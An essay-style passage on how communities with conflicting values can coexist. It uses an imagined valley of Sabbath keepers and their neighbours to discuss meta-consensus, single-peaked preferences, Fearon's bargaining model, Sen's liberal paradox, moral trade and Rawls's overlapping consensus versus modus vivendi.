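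In a harder case, a mediator in Colorado brought together 60 to 70 people to advise the state on HIV and AIDS, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to continue unless the group treated AIDS as a public health issue, not a moral one, but the Christians saw it as entirely moral. After many meetings, the group agreed in writing that prevention should suit communities "with a range of moral perspectives". It recommended moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians disliked.

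This was close to "live and let live", but it covered only one policy. The Christians still thought that the state should deny gay people legal protection. When people began discussing whether being gay was a lifestyle choice, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

Dryzek and Niemeyer think that Rawls's overlapping consensus could not have achieved this. They discuss an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which four groups endorse religious toleration for different moral reasons. Some Christians think each person answers to God for his own beliefs, some secular thinkers argue that force cannot change beliefs, followers of Kant value autonomy most, and followers of Mill want ideas to compete freely. Dryzek and Niemeyer object that all four groups are liberals of some sort. Rawls also defines a reasonable person as someone committed to basic liberal principles, so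 it is no surprise that reasonable people accept them. Waldron doubts that the four groups would mean the same thing by toleration in a real dispute. In Colorado, everyone wanted less suffering and death from the start, which looks like a basis for an overlapping consensus, but the talks were still stuck.

The objection has force against anyone who expects Rawls's idea to cover every sect. But it's unclear whether meta-consensus reaches much further. Dryzek and Niemeyer don't want it to include Nazi values or a preference for other people's suffering, so they too need a test for which values to include. And a keeper has to concede more to accept the neighbours' wish to plough as a legitimate value than to leave them alone.

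### Three voters and a left-to-right order

In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, List (2002) distinguishes substantive agreement, in which people have the same preferences, from agreement at a meta-level, in which they think about an issue in terms of the same dimension but may take opposite positions on it. Later writers call the second kind meta-agreement. It is important in voting theory because majority preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

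Suppose the valley votes on the same three arrangements: a compulsory Sabbath (A), separate calendars (B) and no Sabbath for anyone (C). A keeper ranks them ABC, from best to worst, and a farmer across the river ranks them BCA. A miller ranks them CAB, because he would like to work every day but above all wants the whole valley on one timetable. The keeper and the miller prefer A to B, the keeper and the farmer prefer B to C, and the farmer and the miller prefer C to A. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, which is Condorcet's paradox. Whoever sets the order of the votes can also choose the winner. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

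If a trader who ranks the options CBA replaces the miller, separate calendars (B) win whatever the order of voting. B beats A with the votes of the farmer and the trader, and beats C with the votes of the keeper and the farmer. The voters still disagree about what is best, but all three rankings now fit a single line from A on the left through B to C on the right. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes the other options less as they get further from it in either direction.

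Preferences that fit a line in this way are single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats or ties with every other option. No single line fits the preferences of the miller, the keeper and the farmer. A voter whose preferences fit a line of three options can't rank the middle one last, but each option is the last choice of one of these three voters.

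List describes three steps by which discussion could bring people's preferences closer to single-peaked. People agree on one relevant dimension, agree where each option lies on it, and then each rank the options by distance from their own favourite position. He considers the first step the hardest, because it means agreeing on a normative question. He also notes that preferences can happen to be single-peaked even if people think about the issue in different ways.

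### What happened in deliberative polls

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion has this effect. They used nine deliberative polls, in which organisers interview a random sample, bring them together for a weekend of discussion in small groups and with experts, then ask the same questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy, the Australian head of state, and an airport in New Haven. For each issue, the researchers found the left-to-right order that fitted the most participants and recorded what share that was.

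That share rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the change depended on how much public attention an issue had already received.

| Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with little prior attention | 49% | 63% |
| Three with moderate attention | 31% | 42% |
| Three with much attention | 75% | 74% |

The largest rise, from 52 to 80 percent, was on sharing tax revenue among the towns around New Haven. The 75 percent for the prominent issues is less impressive because each had only three options. Any order of three options fits four of the six possible rankings, so some order must fit at least two thirds of people who rank the options without ties. When List and colleagues adjusted roughly for this, there were still clear increases on the obscure issues and none on the prominent ones.

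Participants' agreement on a first choice increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. In one Texas poll, 103 people ranked new wind or solar plants first before the weekend and 25 ranked conservation first. Afterwards, 65 ranked wind or solar first and 115 ranked conservation first, and first choices were more divided overall. Yet the share of participants whose rankings fitted a single order rose from 41 to 56 percent.

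Learning seems to have mattered. On the ten issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share rose by about 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among the rest. In an experiment in New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. Preferences about revenue sharing became more orderly mostly while each group was discussing it, which supports a causal interpretation.

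The results on prominent issues are the least encouraging, and they are the most relevant to the valley, where people have argued about the Sabbath all their lives. List and colleagues expected little change on such issues because years of everyday argument should already have put preferences in order, but three cases are too few to show that this is the reason. Also, none of the polls was about how God wants people to live. Theory gives some further reason for caution. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) reports computer simulations in which participants with a strong bias towards their own opinions tended to end up with irrational group preferences after deliberating, whether or not they reached a meta-agreement.

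Preferences can also be orderly for bad reasons. In the Australian poll, the order that fitted most people changed over the weekend, and the winner changed from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that campaigners had created the earlier order. Monarchists and supporters of direct election had joined in attacking the appointed president as the choice of an untrustworthy political elite, and voters had learned to see the question that way.

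### The price of a common dimension

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that discussion may make preferences more single-peaked, but deny that meta-agreement is a modest or pluralist way to achieve this. In one of their examples, a state could ban religious schools, allow them as private schools or pay for them. A supporter and an opponent of religious education may rank these policies in opposite orders and still agree that the issue is how available religious education should be.

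Ottonelli and Porello argue that for this to work, the parties must agree on a lot. They need a pair of values that they regard as opposites, because if everyone accepted a single value as decisive, they would all rank the options in the same way. If the dimension runs from productivity to fairness, for instance, every gain in one has to be a loss in the other. The parties must also mean the same things by the words for these values and agree on the facts about each policy. People often agree that a goal matters but disagree about which policy serves it, so Ottonelli and Porello think that the supposedly easy factual step may be the hard one.

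They also think that meta-agreement suppresses differences in how people understand the world, a kind of pluralism that liberals care about. A conservative, a libertarian and a feminist can all favour gender equality but mean different things by it, so the same maternity law may seem equal to one and unequal to another. Such people can sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on how to describe it. But if they first have to place themselves between two poles, their differences turn into opposition, and anyone whose ranking doesn't fit the line between those poles risks looking irrational.

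The miller's case shows why this last charge can be unfair. His ranking makes sense if the issue is whether the valley shares a timetable, because separate calendars are then the worst option rather than a compromise. A keeper might agree that they are the worst option, believing that a Sabbath observed on only one bank is a mockery. Calling either of them confused assumes that separate calendars belong in the middle, which is part of what the valley is arguing about.

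This criticism doesn't undermine the figures from the polls, which measured whether rankings fitted a line, not whether participants shared a way of thinking. But it does make it unsafe to infer from orderly preferences that people with different worldviews have come to understand one another. List and colleagues also allow that the rankings may fit a line because people copy those of politicians they identify with, though they think the results on knowledge show more than copying.

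### Orderly votes and protected minorities

Even a perfect meta-agreement would not stop a majority of the neighbours from voting to abolish pluralism. Separate calendars won the second vote only because the median voter happened to favour them. Suppose that the valley has five voters, with three keepers who rank the options ABC, the farmer who ranks them BCA and the trader who ranks them CBA. All five rankings fit the same line, so there is no cycle to exploit, but the compulsory Sabbath (A) still beats each alternative by three votes to two.

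The shared preference for x settles even less. It would help people in the valley act together against a flood, but it wouldn't help them decide what the calendar should be.

Normative meta-consensus gives pluralism some support, because people who regard each other's values as legitimate have a reason to look for arrangements with room for both, as the group in Colorado did. But it doesn't guarantee that they will settle on one. Twelve citizens on a jury about the Bloomfield Track came to see the environment and the community as less opposed than they had thought, and agreed that the real choice was between closing the road and every other option. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road to everybody.

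Pluralism would gain most from the part of preference meta-consensus that concerns which options are acceptable at all. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's wish to exclude external preferences, which they describe as wishes for harm to others, and the German constitution's refusal to let voters choose a party of the extreme right. If the keepers and the neighbours both ruled out any calendar that binds the other side, they would have adopted most of pluralism. Because this agreement would settle something concrete, it is much harder to reach than agreement on human flourishing. The three keepers, for example, would have to leave the compulsory Sabbath off the ballot in a year when they had the votes to pass it.

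## When coexistence beats a fight for control

The three keepers might leave the compulsory Sabbath off the ballot simply because they expect the neighbours to take up arms against it. A community that wants to impose its way of life may have to fight for the power to do so, and even the winner of a fight loses something. If both sides foresee this, they have a reason to divide the valley instead, whatever they think of each other's customs.

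Political scientists have worked out this reasoning for wars between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle that both sides would do better to agree on the result of a war beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both.

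The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. To find it for the valley, suppose that controlling all the land is worth 1 to either side and controlling none is worth 0. The keepers would win a fight with probability p, the winner would rule everywhere, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by c. Let x be the keepers' share of the land, and suppose for now that each side values its share in proportion to its size.

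- Fighting is worth p − c to the keepers, so they accept any x of at least p − c.
- Fighting is worth 1 − p − c to the neighbours, who would keep 1 − x in a deal. They accept any x up to p + c.

If p is 0.6 and c is 0.1, both sides would rather accept any division that gives the keepers between 0.5 and 0.7 of the valley than fight. Each community would follow its own calendar on its own land, so any deal in this range is a form of pluralism.

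Such a truce doesn't require anyone to be tolerant. Philosophers call it a modus vivendi, which each side keeps because doing so serves its interests under the present balance of power. The terms depend on strength, not on fairness, so a division that works now may stop working if the balance changes. If the keepers had a 95 percent chance of winning, for example, the neighbours would do better to accept no land at all than to fight.

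### When half the valley is worth less than half

People don't always value land in proportion to its area. A community that mainly needs somewhere to pray and farm in peace gets most of what it wants from its first few fields. One way to represent this is to value a share at its square root, so that half the valley is worth about 0.71. The keepers then accept any x whose square root is at least 0.5, which means at least 0.25 of the land. The neighbours need a share whose square root is at least 0.3, or 0.09 of the land, so they accept any x up to 0.91. Even if the fighting itself did no harm, both sides would prefer any x between 0.36 and 0.84 to a fight, because a sure share would spare them the risk of losing everything.

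But a preacher might persuade the keepers that a Sabbath observed on only one bank is hardly worth having. Suppose the neighbours feel the same way about their own customs, and both sides value a share of the valley at its square, so that half is worth a quarter as much as the whole. The keepers now need at least 0.71 of the land and the neighbours at least 0.55, which adds up to more than the whole valley, so no division satisfies both. The damage from fighting would have to reach 0.24 for each side before even one division was acceptable to both, and that division would give the keepers 0.6 of the land.

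Fearon leaves this case out by assuming that leaders like a sure half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. He argues that a leader with the opposite preference would be like a compulsive gambler, and that few leaders have been, with Hitler as a possible exception. This argument seems too hasty for conflicts about how everyone should live. As Fearon notes, what counts as a taste for risk depends on what one is measuring. A Sabbath keeper may never gamble and still think that a half-kept Sabbath is worth much less than half of a fully kept one.

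Even then, both sides would do better to draw lots for control of the whole valley, with a 60 percent chance for the keepers, than to fight. The draw is worth 0.6 to the keepers and 0.4 to the neighbours, while a fight is worth 0.5 and 0.3, because the draw offers the same chances without the damage of fighting. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. In the valley, a lottery would save lives, but it would leave one ruler and no diversity.

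The draw would also be hard to enforce. If the keepers lost, they would get nothing by honouring the result, but they would still have their army and could expect 0.5 from using it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would gain by breaking it. A division inside the bargaining range avoids this problem as long as p stays the same, because each side continues to prefer it to fighting.

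The sides could also take turns, with the keepers ruling for three years out of every five. If they add up the value of the years, taking turns is worth as much to them as the draw. Fearon points out that nobody seems to have suggested anything similar when France and Prussia quarrelled over which prince should rule Spain, because alternating kings would have broken too many conventions. In the valley, the keepers would have to hand over power at the end of their third year, and each year would still have a single law.

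### Minding what happens across the river

So far each side has cared only about its own land. The keepers, however, have an external preference, since they also mind what the neighbours do on theirs. Suppose that each side loses n for every unit of land the other side holds. A share x is then worth x − n(1 − x) to the keepers. Winning a fight is worth 1 and losing it is worth −n, so fighting is worth p − n(1 − p) − c on average. The keepers prefer the deal when

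x ≥ p − c / (1 + n).

The same steps for the neighbours give x ≤ p + c / (1 + n). The range shrinks from 2c to 2c / (1 + n).

With n = 4, the keepers lose four times as much from each field the neighbours work on the Sabbath as they gain from each field of their own. The neighbours feel just as strongly about each field the keepers leave idle. In a valley of a hundred fields, the keepers would previously have accepted 50 or more, and the neighbours would have let them have up to 70. Now both sides will accept only deals that give the keepers between 58 and 62. The difference in value between ruling everywhere and ruling nowhere has grown from 1 to 5, so a cost of 0.1 is now small compared with what is at stake. Fearon makes the same point about his own cost terms, which measure the costs of war relative to the possible benefits.

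| What the two sides are like | Keepers need at least | Neighbours allow at most |
|---|---|---|
| Value land in proportion | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Satisfied by the first few fields (square root) | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Want all or nearly all (square) | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| In proportion, both with n = 4 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| In proportion, only the keepers with n = 4 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Two communities who dislike each other this much can still agree on a deal. At x = 0.6, the keepers value the deal at 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1, which is bad but still better than the −1.1 they expect from fighting. If they fight, they might lose and have to watch people plough in every field. As long as value rises in proportion to land, no finite n eliminates the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting.

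So how the offence grows with the number of ploughed fields matters more than how strong it is. If every ploughed field offends the keepers equally, they always gain something from having fewer. But if the first field is nearly as bad as all of them, because they believe God punishes whole valleys for the sins of a few, removing some of the fields achieves very little. Their preferences then resemble the squared case, and there may be no division that both sides would prefer to a fight.

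A narrow range is also easy to miss. Suppose the keepers put their chance of winning at 63 percent and the neighbours put it at 58 percent. If neither side has external preferences, both still accept any x between 0.53 and 0.68. With n = 4, the keepers demand at least 0.61 and the neighbours offer at most 0.60, so a disagreement of five percentage points is enough to start a war. Talking may not settle the disagreement because, as Fearon explains, each side knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and can get a better deal by exaggerating them.

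The bargaining range depends on what people will fight over, whether or not they ought to. If Sabbath keepers will fight over how their neighbours spend the day, that external preference counts, even though it may be none of their business. A society that is choosing its rules, however, can decide which preferences to take into account.

### The prude, the lewd and the book

The Indian economist Amartya Sen showed that this choice is harder than it looks. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, asked whether a method for turning individual preferences into a ranking for the whole society could meet three conditions:

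- It works whatever preferences people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have at least one pair of options between which their own preference decides for society. This is a very weak form of liberalism, since each could be deciding something as small as whether to read a certain book.

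No method can meet all three. Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a restatement by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which Lewd's "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption".

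The trouble comes in three steps.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business. He prefers nobody, so society ranks "nobody" above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's own business. He prefers to read it, so society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody".
3. Both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle society ranks "Prude" above "Lewd".

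Society now prefers nobody reading the book to Prude reading it, Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it to nobody reading it. This is a cycle like the one the keeper, the farmer and the miller produced, though no one has voted. An Econlib article about the example says it ties the liberal society in knots. If each man uses his right, Prude refuses the book and Lewd reads it, though both would prefer that Prude read it.

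The same difficulty arises in the valley when n is greater than 1. Suppose each community has one unit of land and n is 4. If each lives as it likes, each gains 1 from its own customs and loses 4 from the other's, for a total of −3. If each instead gives up its own customs, so that the keepers work on the Sabbath and the neighbours rest, each gains and loses nothing, for a total of 0. Both communities would prefer this absurd arrangement to pluralism, because each cares more about stopping the other than about living in its own way.

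### Signing rights away

Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham accepted Sen's proof but not his definition of liberalism. They held that liberalism protects an action only when nobody else opposes it. Sen rejected this in a reply published under the same title as his original paper. The keepers' neighbours would reject it too, because a right to plough is no use to them if it lapses as soon as a keeper objects.

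Another way out is to not count some preferences. If society considers only what each man wants to read himself, nobody prefers "Prude" to "Lewd", and the cycle disappears. Sen later explored a version of this in which a person who respects the other's rights chooses not to have all his own preferences counted. Lewd might still wish that Prude would read the book but not want anyone to act on that wish. This resembles the toleration that pluralism requires of the keepers. But it works only if at least one party is already tolerant, and Sen's condition that a method should work for any preferences was meant to cover people who aren't.

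Some critics reply that Prude and Lewd can solve the problem themselves by signing a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Each freely gives up a right to get something he wants more. In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), the philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out a rule for when a person would waive a right in this way. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Gibbard's rule therefore treats Prude's right as waived. Only two rankings are left, "Lewd" above "nobody" and "Prude" above "Lewd", so there is no cycle and Prude reads the book.

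This makes the rights consistent with the Pareto principle, but it is less clear that anyone would keep the bargain. Once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude would want to stop reading it. Somebody would have to check that he was really reading, and a state that sent inspectors to do this would do little for liberty.

Contracts of this kind can also end the differences in how people live. Suppose that only the keepers have external preferences. They lose 4 when a neighbour ploughs on the Sabbath, and he gains 1. If they pay him 2 to stop, both sides are better off. Once every neighbour has accepted such a payment, the whole valley rests on the Sabbath without anyone having been forced. Whether this is a failure depends on what one wanted from pluralism. People who value the rule can be satisfied, because each neighbour could have refused. Someone like Schwitzgebel, who values diversity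 for its own sake, has lost that diversity. If the neighbours' council signed for all of them, a farmer who would have refused the money has lost his right to plough on the Sabbath without agreeing to sell it.

Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights are constraints on social choice, not part of a ranking of outcomes. Each person exercises his rights as he chooses, which settles certain facts about the world, and society may choose only among the possibilities that remain. Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it, which leaves society nothing to decide. The two men may make a contract, but nobody may impose its terms on them just because they would both prefer the result.

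This reply serves pluralism best, though it gives up the Pareto principle as a guide to what society may impose. Sen's theorem is a problem for anyone who claims that letting people live by their own values never leads to a result they would all trade for another. A pluralist doesn't need that claim, and can admit that two meddlesome communities would both be happier if each gave up its way of life to spite the other, while still holding that no third party may arrange it.

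Nozick's reply requires people to know what their rights are. *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* (Chung 2018) considers people who all accept individual rights in principle but may disagree over which rights to assign. The miller sees running his mill on the Sabbath as something he does on his own land, while the keepers hear noise during their prayers. According to Mapping Ignorance, Chung proved that Sen's conflict can return even after accounting for such differences in perspective, which some philosophers had hoped would soften it. *Diversity and rights*, by Chung and Brian Kogelmann, concludes more hopefully that people can probably resolve these disagreements consistently if rights are defined properly, though the miller and the keepers would presumably disagree about the proper definition.

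### Trading with people who want something else

Two sides that care about different things can strike a bargain without either giving up its way of life. For example, the neighbours could stop the mill during prayers, and in return the keepers could accept a higher water level at the dam. Philosophers call an exchange moral trade when at least one party makes it for moral reasons. In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine how far such trade could go in the long-term future, after the arrival of AI systems far more capable than humans. They doubt that reflection would lead everyone to the same values, and put more hope in trade between people who still disagree.

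A multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because most collectors would rather have his money. Groups with unusual moral views might do equally well. Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a small minority are total utilitarians, who want the sum of wellbeing to be as large as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, each group gets nearly everything it hoped for.

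Sometimes groups don't need to divide the resources. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they might agree to create a society whose members are very happy and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a hybrid good, and each side can get more of what it values this way than by spending half the resources on its own. Groups may also gain by trading if they value different places or differ in their patience or attitudes to risk.

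Coexistence through deals depends on several conditions. The parties must be able to trust each other, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligent AI could provide iron-clad contracts and find deals that people would otherwise miss. Power must also be spread widely enough that people whose different values make trade worthwhile are still represented. Finally, the rules must allow deals. Under majority vote, a majority may ban something that it doesn't particularly value but a minority values highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries.

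MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less optimistic about groups that want as much as possible of one very specific thing and value each additional galaxy as much as the last. The best use of a galaxy on one such view is likely to be nearly worthless on another, so a compromise may achieve little more than if each side kept its own resources. Superficial similarity between views can even make a useful trade harder. In their example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship both gods at once. The keepers might likewise find it easier to deal with the neighbours, who only want to get their hay in, than with a rival sect that wants everyone to rest on a different day.

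The keepers and the rival sect could still have a reason to live in peace. In the bargaining model, two sides that value land in strict proportion to how much they hold gain nothing by exchanging fields, but both avoid the losses of a war. Coexistence can therefore benefit them even when moral trade can't, though it achieves less, since nobody in the model ends up close to having everything he wants.

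### Threats

Moral trade is possible because people care about what others do, but that concern also makes them vulnerable to extortion. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he agrees, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. In the valley, a neighbour with no interest in working on the Sabbath could threaten to beat a drum outside the prayer house every week until the keepers paid him to stay at home, and he could charge more the more they minded the drumming.

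If people carry out even a few such threats, the damage could outweigh the gains from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if executed threats use up 1 percent of all resources, the future loses at most 2 percentage points of its value when good and bad things count equally, but is worse than nothing overall when bad things count a hundred times as much as good ones. People with the right moral views may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. If threats could be prevented, MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade would fall short of a mostly great future only on views on which every additional galaxy is worth as much as the last.

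It may be difficult to prevent people from threatening to destroy what someone else values. Most legal systems punish blackmail, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that existing laws don't rule out every such threat, and they aren't sure that people with different values would agree on a law that did, or keep obeying it. They add that they have not looked into the problem in depth. Little public writing exists on it, partly because learning about such threats can make people more likely to use them.

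Threats are also harder to separate from peaceful bargaining than the drummer example suggests. In Fearon's model, the least the keepers would accept, p − c, is what they could expect to get by attacking. If the neighbours had farmed the whole valley alone until the keepers arrived last spring with a slightly larger army, any division would leave the neighbours worse off than they would have been without the keepers. But with p at 0.6 and c at 0.1, the neighbours would still do better to hand over half the valley than to fight for it.

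## Whether the agreement survives a change in power

A division of the valley that both communities prefer to war may not last if one of them grows stronger. Suppose the keepers hold 0.6 of the land, and a war would inflict losses on each side worth 0.1 of the land. The keepers are satisfied with their share while their chance of winning is 60 percent. A generation later, their larger families have raised that chance to 80 percent. Fighting is now worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to them, so they demand at least 0.7.

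The two sides can still avoid war, because the neighbours would now let the other side have as much as 0.9 of the valley rather than fight. But the neighbours will lose at least a quarter of their land, and perhaps three quarters, under any border that both sides accept. If they see this coming, they have a reason to attack early, because fighting at the old odds is worth 0.3 to them and waiting could leave them with 0.1 for good.

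The border at 0.6 survives as long as the keepers' chance of winning stays between 50 and 70 percent. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, the border would just survive a rise to 80 percent. But if each side minds the other's fields four times as much as it values its own, the original range of 50 to 70 percent shrinks to between 58 and 62 percent. So truces are most fragile between communities that can't stand each other's customs.

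### A treaty and a shared principle

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state keeps the treaty because doing so serves its interests, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But each is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

His example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. When they accepted toleration, neither side thought it was right in itself, so either would have dropped it once it became dominant.

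Rawls contrasts this with a society in which three kinds of citizen support the same liberties. Some have a religion that teaches faith must be free. Others follow a philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, which values freedom in all of life. The rest have no complete system but think that political values such as fair cooperation normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three groups think the liberties are right, which makes this an overlapping consensus rather than a truce. If the religious group grew from a tenth of the population to nine tenths, its faith would still require it to leave the others alone.

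The same difference can exist within one community. Some keepers may leave the mill alone because they believe that God takes no pleasure in forced rest, and others only because they fear a war. As keepers grow from one fifth of the valley to four fifths, the first reason stays as strong as it was, but the second weakens.

Like zealots, utilitarians might fail this test. Rawls doubts that they can reliably support equal liberties, because suppressing a few people's liberties might sometimes raise total welfare. In a valley with eighty distressed keepers and twenty contented neighbours, a utilitarian might have to recalculate every spring whether equal liberties still produced the most welfare. Rawls hopes that utilitarians can find a version of their view that supports liberty indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare.

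### Why Rawls thought interests were not enough

Rawls later called his aim "stability for the right reasons". As Mittiga (2016), in *Pluralist Partially Comprehensive Doctrines, Moral Motivation, and the Problem of Stability*, explains, a society has it when citizens act from principles of justice, and don't merely act in accordance with them because the state would punish them otherwise. The case for thinking that only moral endorsement can provide this goes roughly as follows:

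1. Under free institutions, people go on holding conflicting views about how to live. Only oppression could bring them all to one view.
2. A democracy lasts only if most of its politically active citizens support it willingly.
3. Self-interest and group interest support an arrangement only while circumstances keep those interests aligned. Over generations, circumstances change, including which group is strongest.
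4. Support that rests on interests alone will therefore be fragile.
5. People can also come to see an arrangement as fair, and they will do their part in it if they are reasonably sure that others will too.
6. Someone who thinks a principle is right, for reasons in her own worldview, has the same reason to keep it after her group gains power.
7. So an agreement can be stable whatever the distribution of power only if people support it on moral grounds.

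The conclusion is partly true by definition. If the right reasons are moral ones, no truce can be stable for the right reasons, however long it lasts. But the claim that interests can't keep an agreement going when power shifts could turn out to be false.

The sixth step is also conditional. Rawls says that support will continue as long as people affirm their views and don't revise them. An overlapping consensus therefore protects the neighbours if births make the keepers more numerous, but not if the preacher changes what the keepers believe.

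Rawls wants a constitution to fix the basic liberties once and for all, so that no majority can vote on them. If they stay open to a vote, every election becomes more dangerous, and people who insist on keeping them open show that they are ready to restart the dispute when they have a better chance of winning. The neighbours would draw the same conclusion about the keepers if they left the compulsory Sabbath off the ballot for only one year.

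### Self-interest under a common government

Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, rejects the comparison with a treaty. States that sign a treaty have no common government, and their armies grow or shrink regardless of the treaty. In a democracy, the agreement itself creates the power that groups compete for, and everyone who accepts it knows that this power will change hands. Self-interested citizens accept the agreement only if they expect to be better off with it both in and out of office.

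Basu relies on formal work on self-enforcing democracy by political scientists such as Adam Przeworski and Barry Weingast. They assume that citizens care only about their own advantage and ask when a democracy would last anyway. Sonia Mittal and Weingast give four conditions:

- The agreement sets rules and limits on what the government may do.
- Citizens believe that they are better off with the agreement than without it.
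- They defend it against leaders who break it, even when the leaders are attacking someone else's rights.
- They coordinate, so that each can expect the others to join in.

Even selfish people have a motive to meet the third condition. If a keeper does nothing while the council seizes a neighbour's fields, her neighbours won't help when the council comes for hers. A leader who expects most of the valley to resist a seizure is unlikely to attempt one. Basu concludes that self-interested citizens can compromise, accept lost votes and protect their opponents, much as Rawls's fair-minded citizens do.

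This is a good answer to Rawls for ordinary changes of government, but it works less well for a lasting change in the communities' relative sizes. Suppose that a year of controlling the council is worth 1 to the keepers, a year in opposition is worth 0.6, a year of ruling without limits is worth 1.2, and a year under someone else's unlimited rule is worth 0. If the communities are equal in size and each wins half the elections, the agreement is worth an average of 0.8 a year to the keepers. A coup with an even chance of success is worth only 0.6, so they obey the rules. Once they outnumber the neighbours four to one, they win every election and the agreement is worth 1, but a coup now has a 90 percent chance of success and is worth 1.08, so they have more to gain by breaking the agreement.

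Basu defines a self-enforcing agreement as one that gives every significant group enough reason to comply, so an agreement that breaks down like this was not self-enforcing in the new conditions. She also accepts that unforeseen events can remove people's reasons to comply. Her argument shows that self-interest can sometimes sustain an agreement through changes in power, but the neighbours would still have to find out whether it will sustain theirs. Their chances are better if the keepers also quarrel among themselves. A keeper who owns a mill may need the neighbours' votes against keepers who want the water for their fields.

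### Peace without shared principles

Other defenders of the modus vivendi think Rawls was wrong to ask for agreement on justice at all. *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* (Ferrara, 2018) discusses the case John Gray made in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). Gray distinguished a liberal tradition that treats toleration as a means to truth, and expects other ways of life to disappear eventually, from one that treats it as a condition of peace between ways of life that will go on differing. He preferred the second. He thought that people's values conflict over justice just as they do over the good life, and that Rawls had accounted only for conflicts over the good life. In his view, a regime is legitimate if it mediates such conflicts successfully, and nearly every way of life has interests that make peace worth pursuing.

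The British philosopher Bernard Williams also started from order and safety. He thought a state must secure these, along with protection, trust and the conditions of cooperation, before anyone can deal with other political questions. But he added that one group's terror against another can't count as a solution, because it is part of the problem. In his view, a state must offer the people under it an acceptable justification of its power, though that justification doesn't have to be liberal in every time and place.

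Ferrara argues that these writers bring back the moral limits they wanted to do without. Gray held that modus vivendi has limits, and he took them from universal human values. People accept such limits because they think some ways of treating others are wrong, not merely because accepting them is in their interest. Gray therefore needs the distinction between reasons of principle and reasons of prudence, which he had called untenable. Ferrara compares him to a pacifist who makes an exception for self-defence and so becomes a just war theorist with unusually strict conditions. Without any limits, a deal in Syria between the Assad government, Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front would be the same kind of arrangement as the coexistence of different ways of life in France.

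The charge succeeds against Gray's claim about reasons, but it has little to do with whether truces last. It also allows a truce with a few moral limits. The keepers and the neighbours could both think it wicked to burn down a family's house, and settle everything else by strength. *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy* (Rossi, 2010) quotes another defender, John Horton, who describes a modus vivendi as "a mix of morality and power". Horton thinks that people who lose a political argument may sometimes accept the result more readily as a rough compromise that gives every side something than as the outcome of correct public reasoning. But Basu points out that defenders who add norms and values to interests no longer answer Rawls's complaint, which was about agreements that rest on interests alone.

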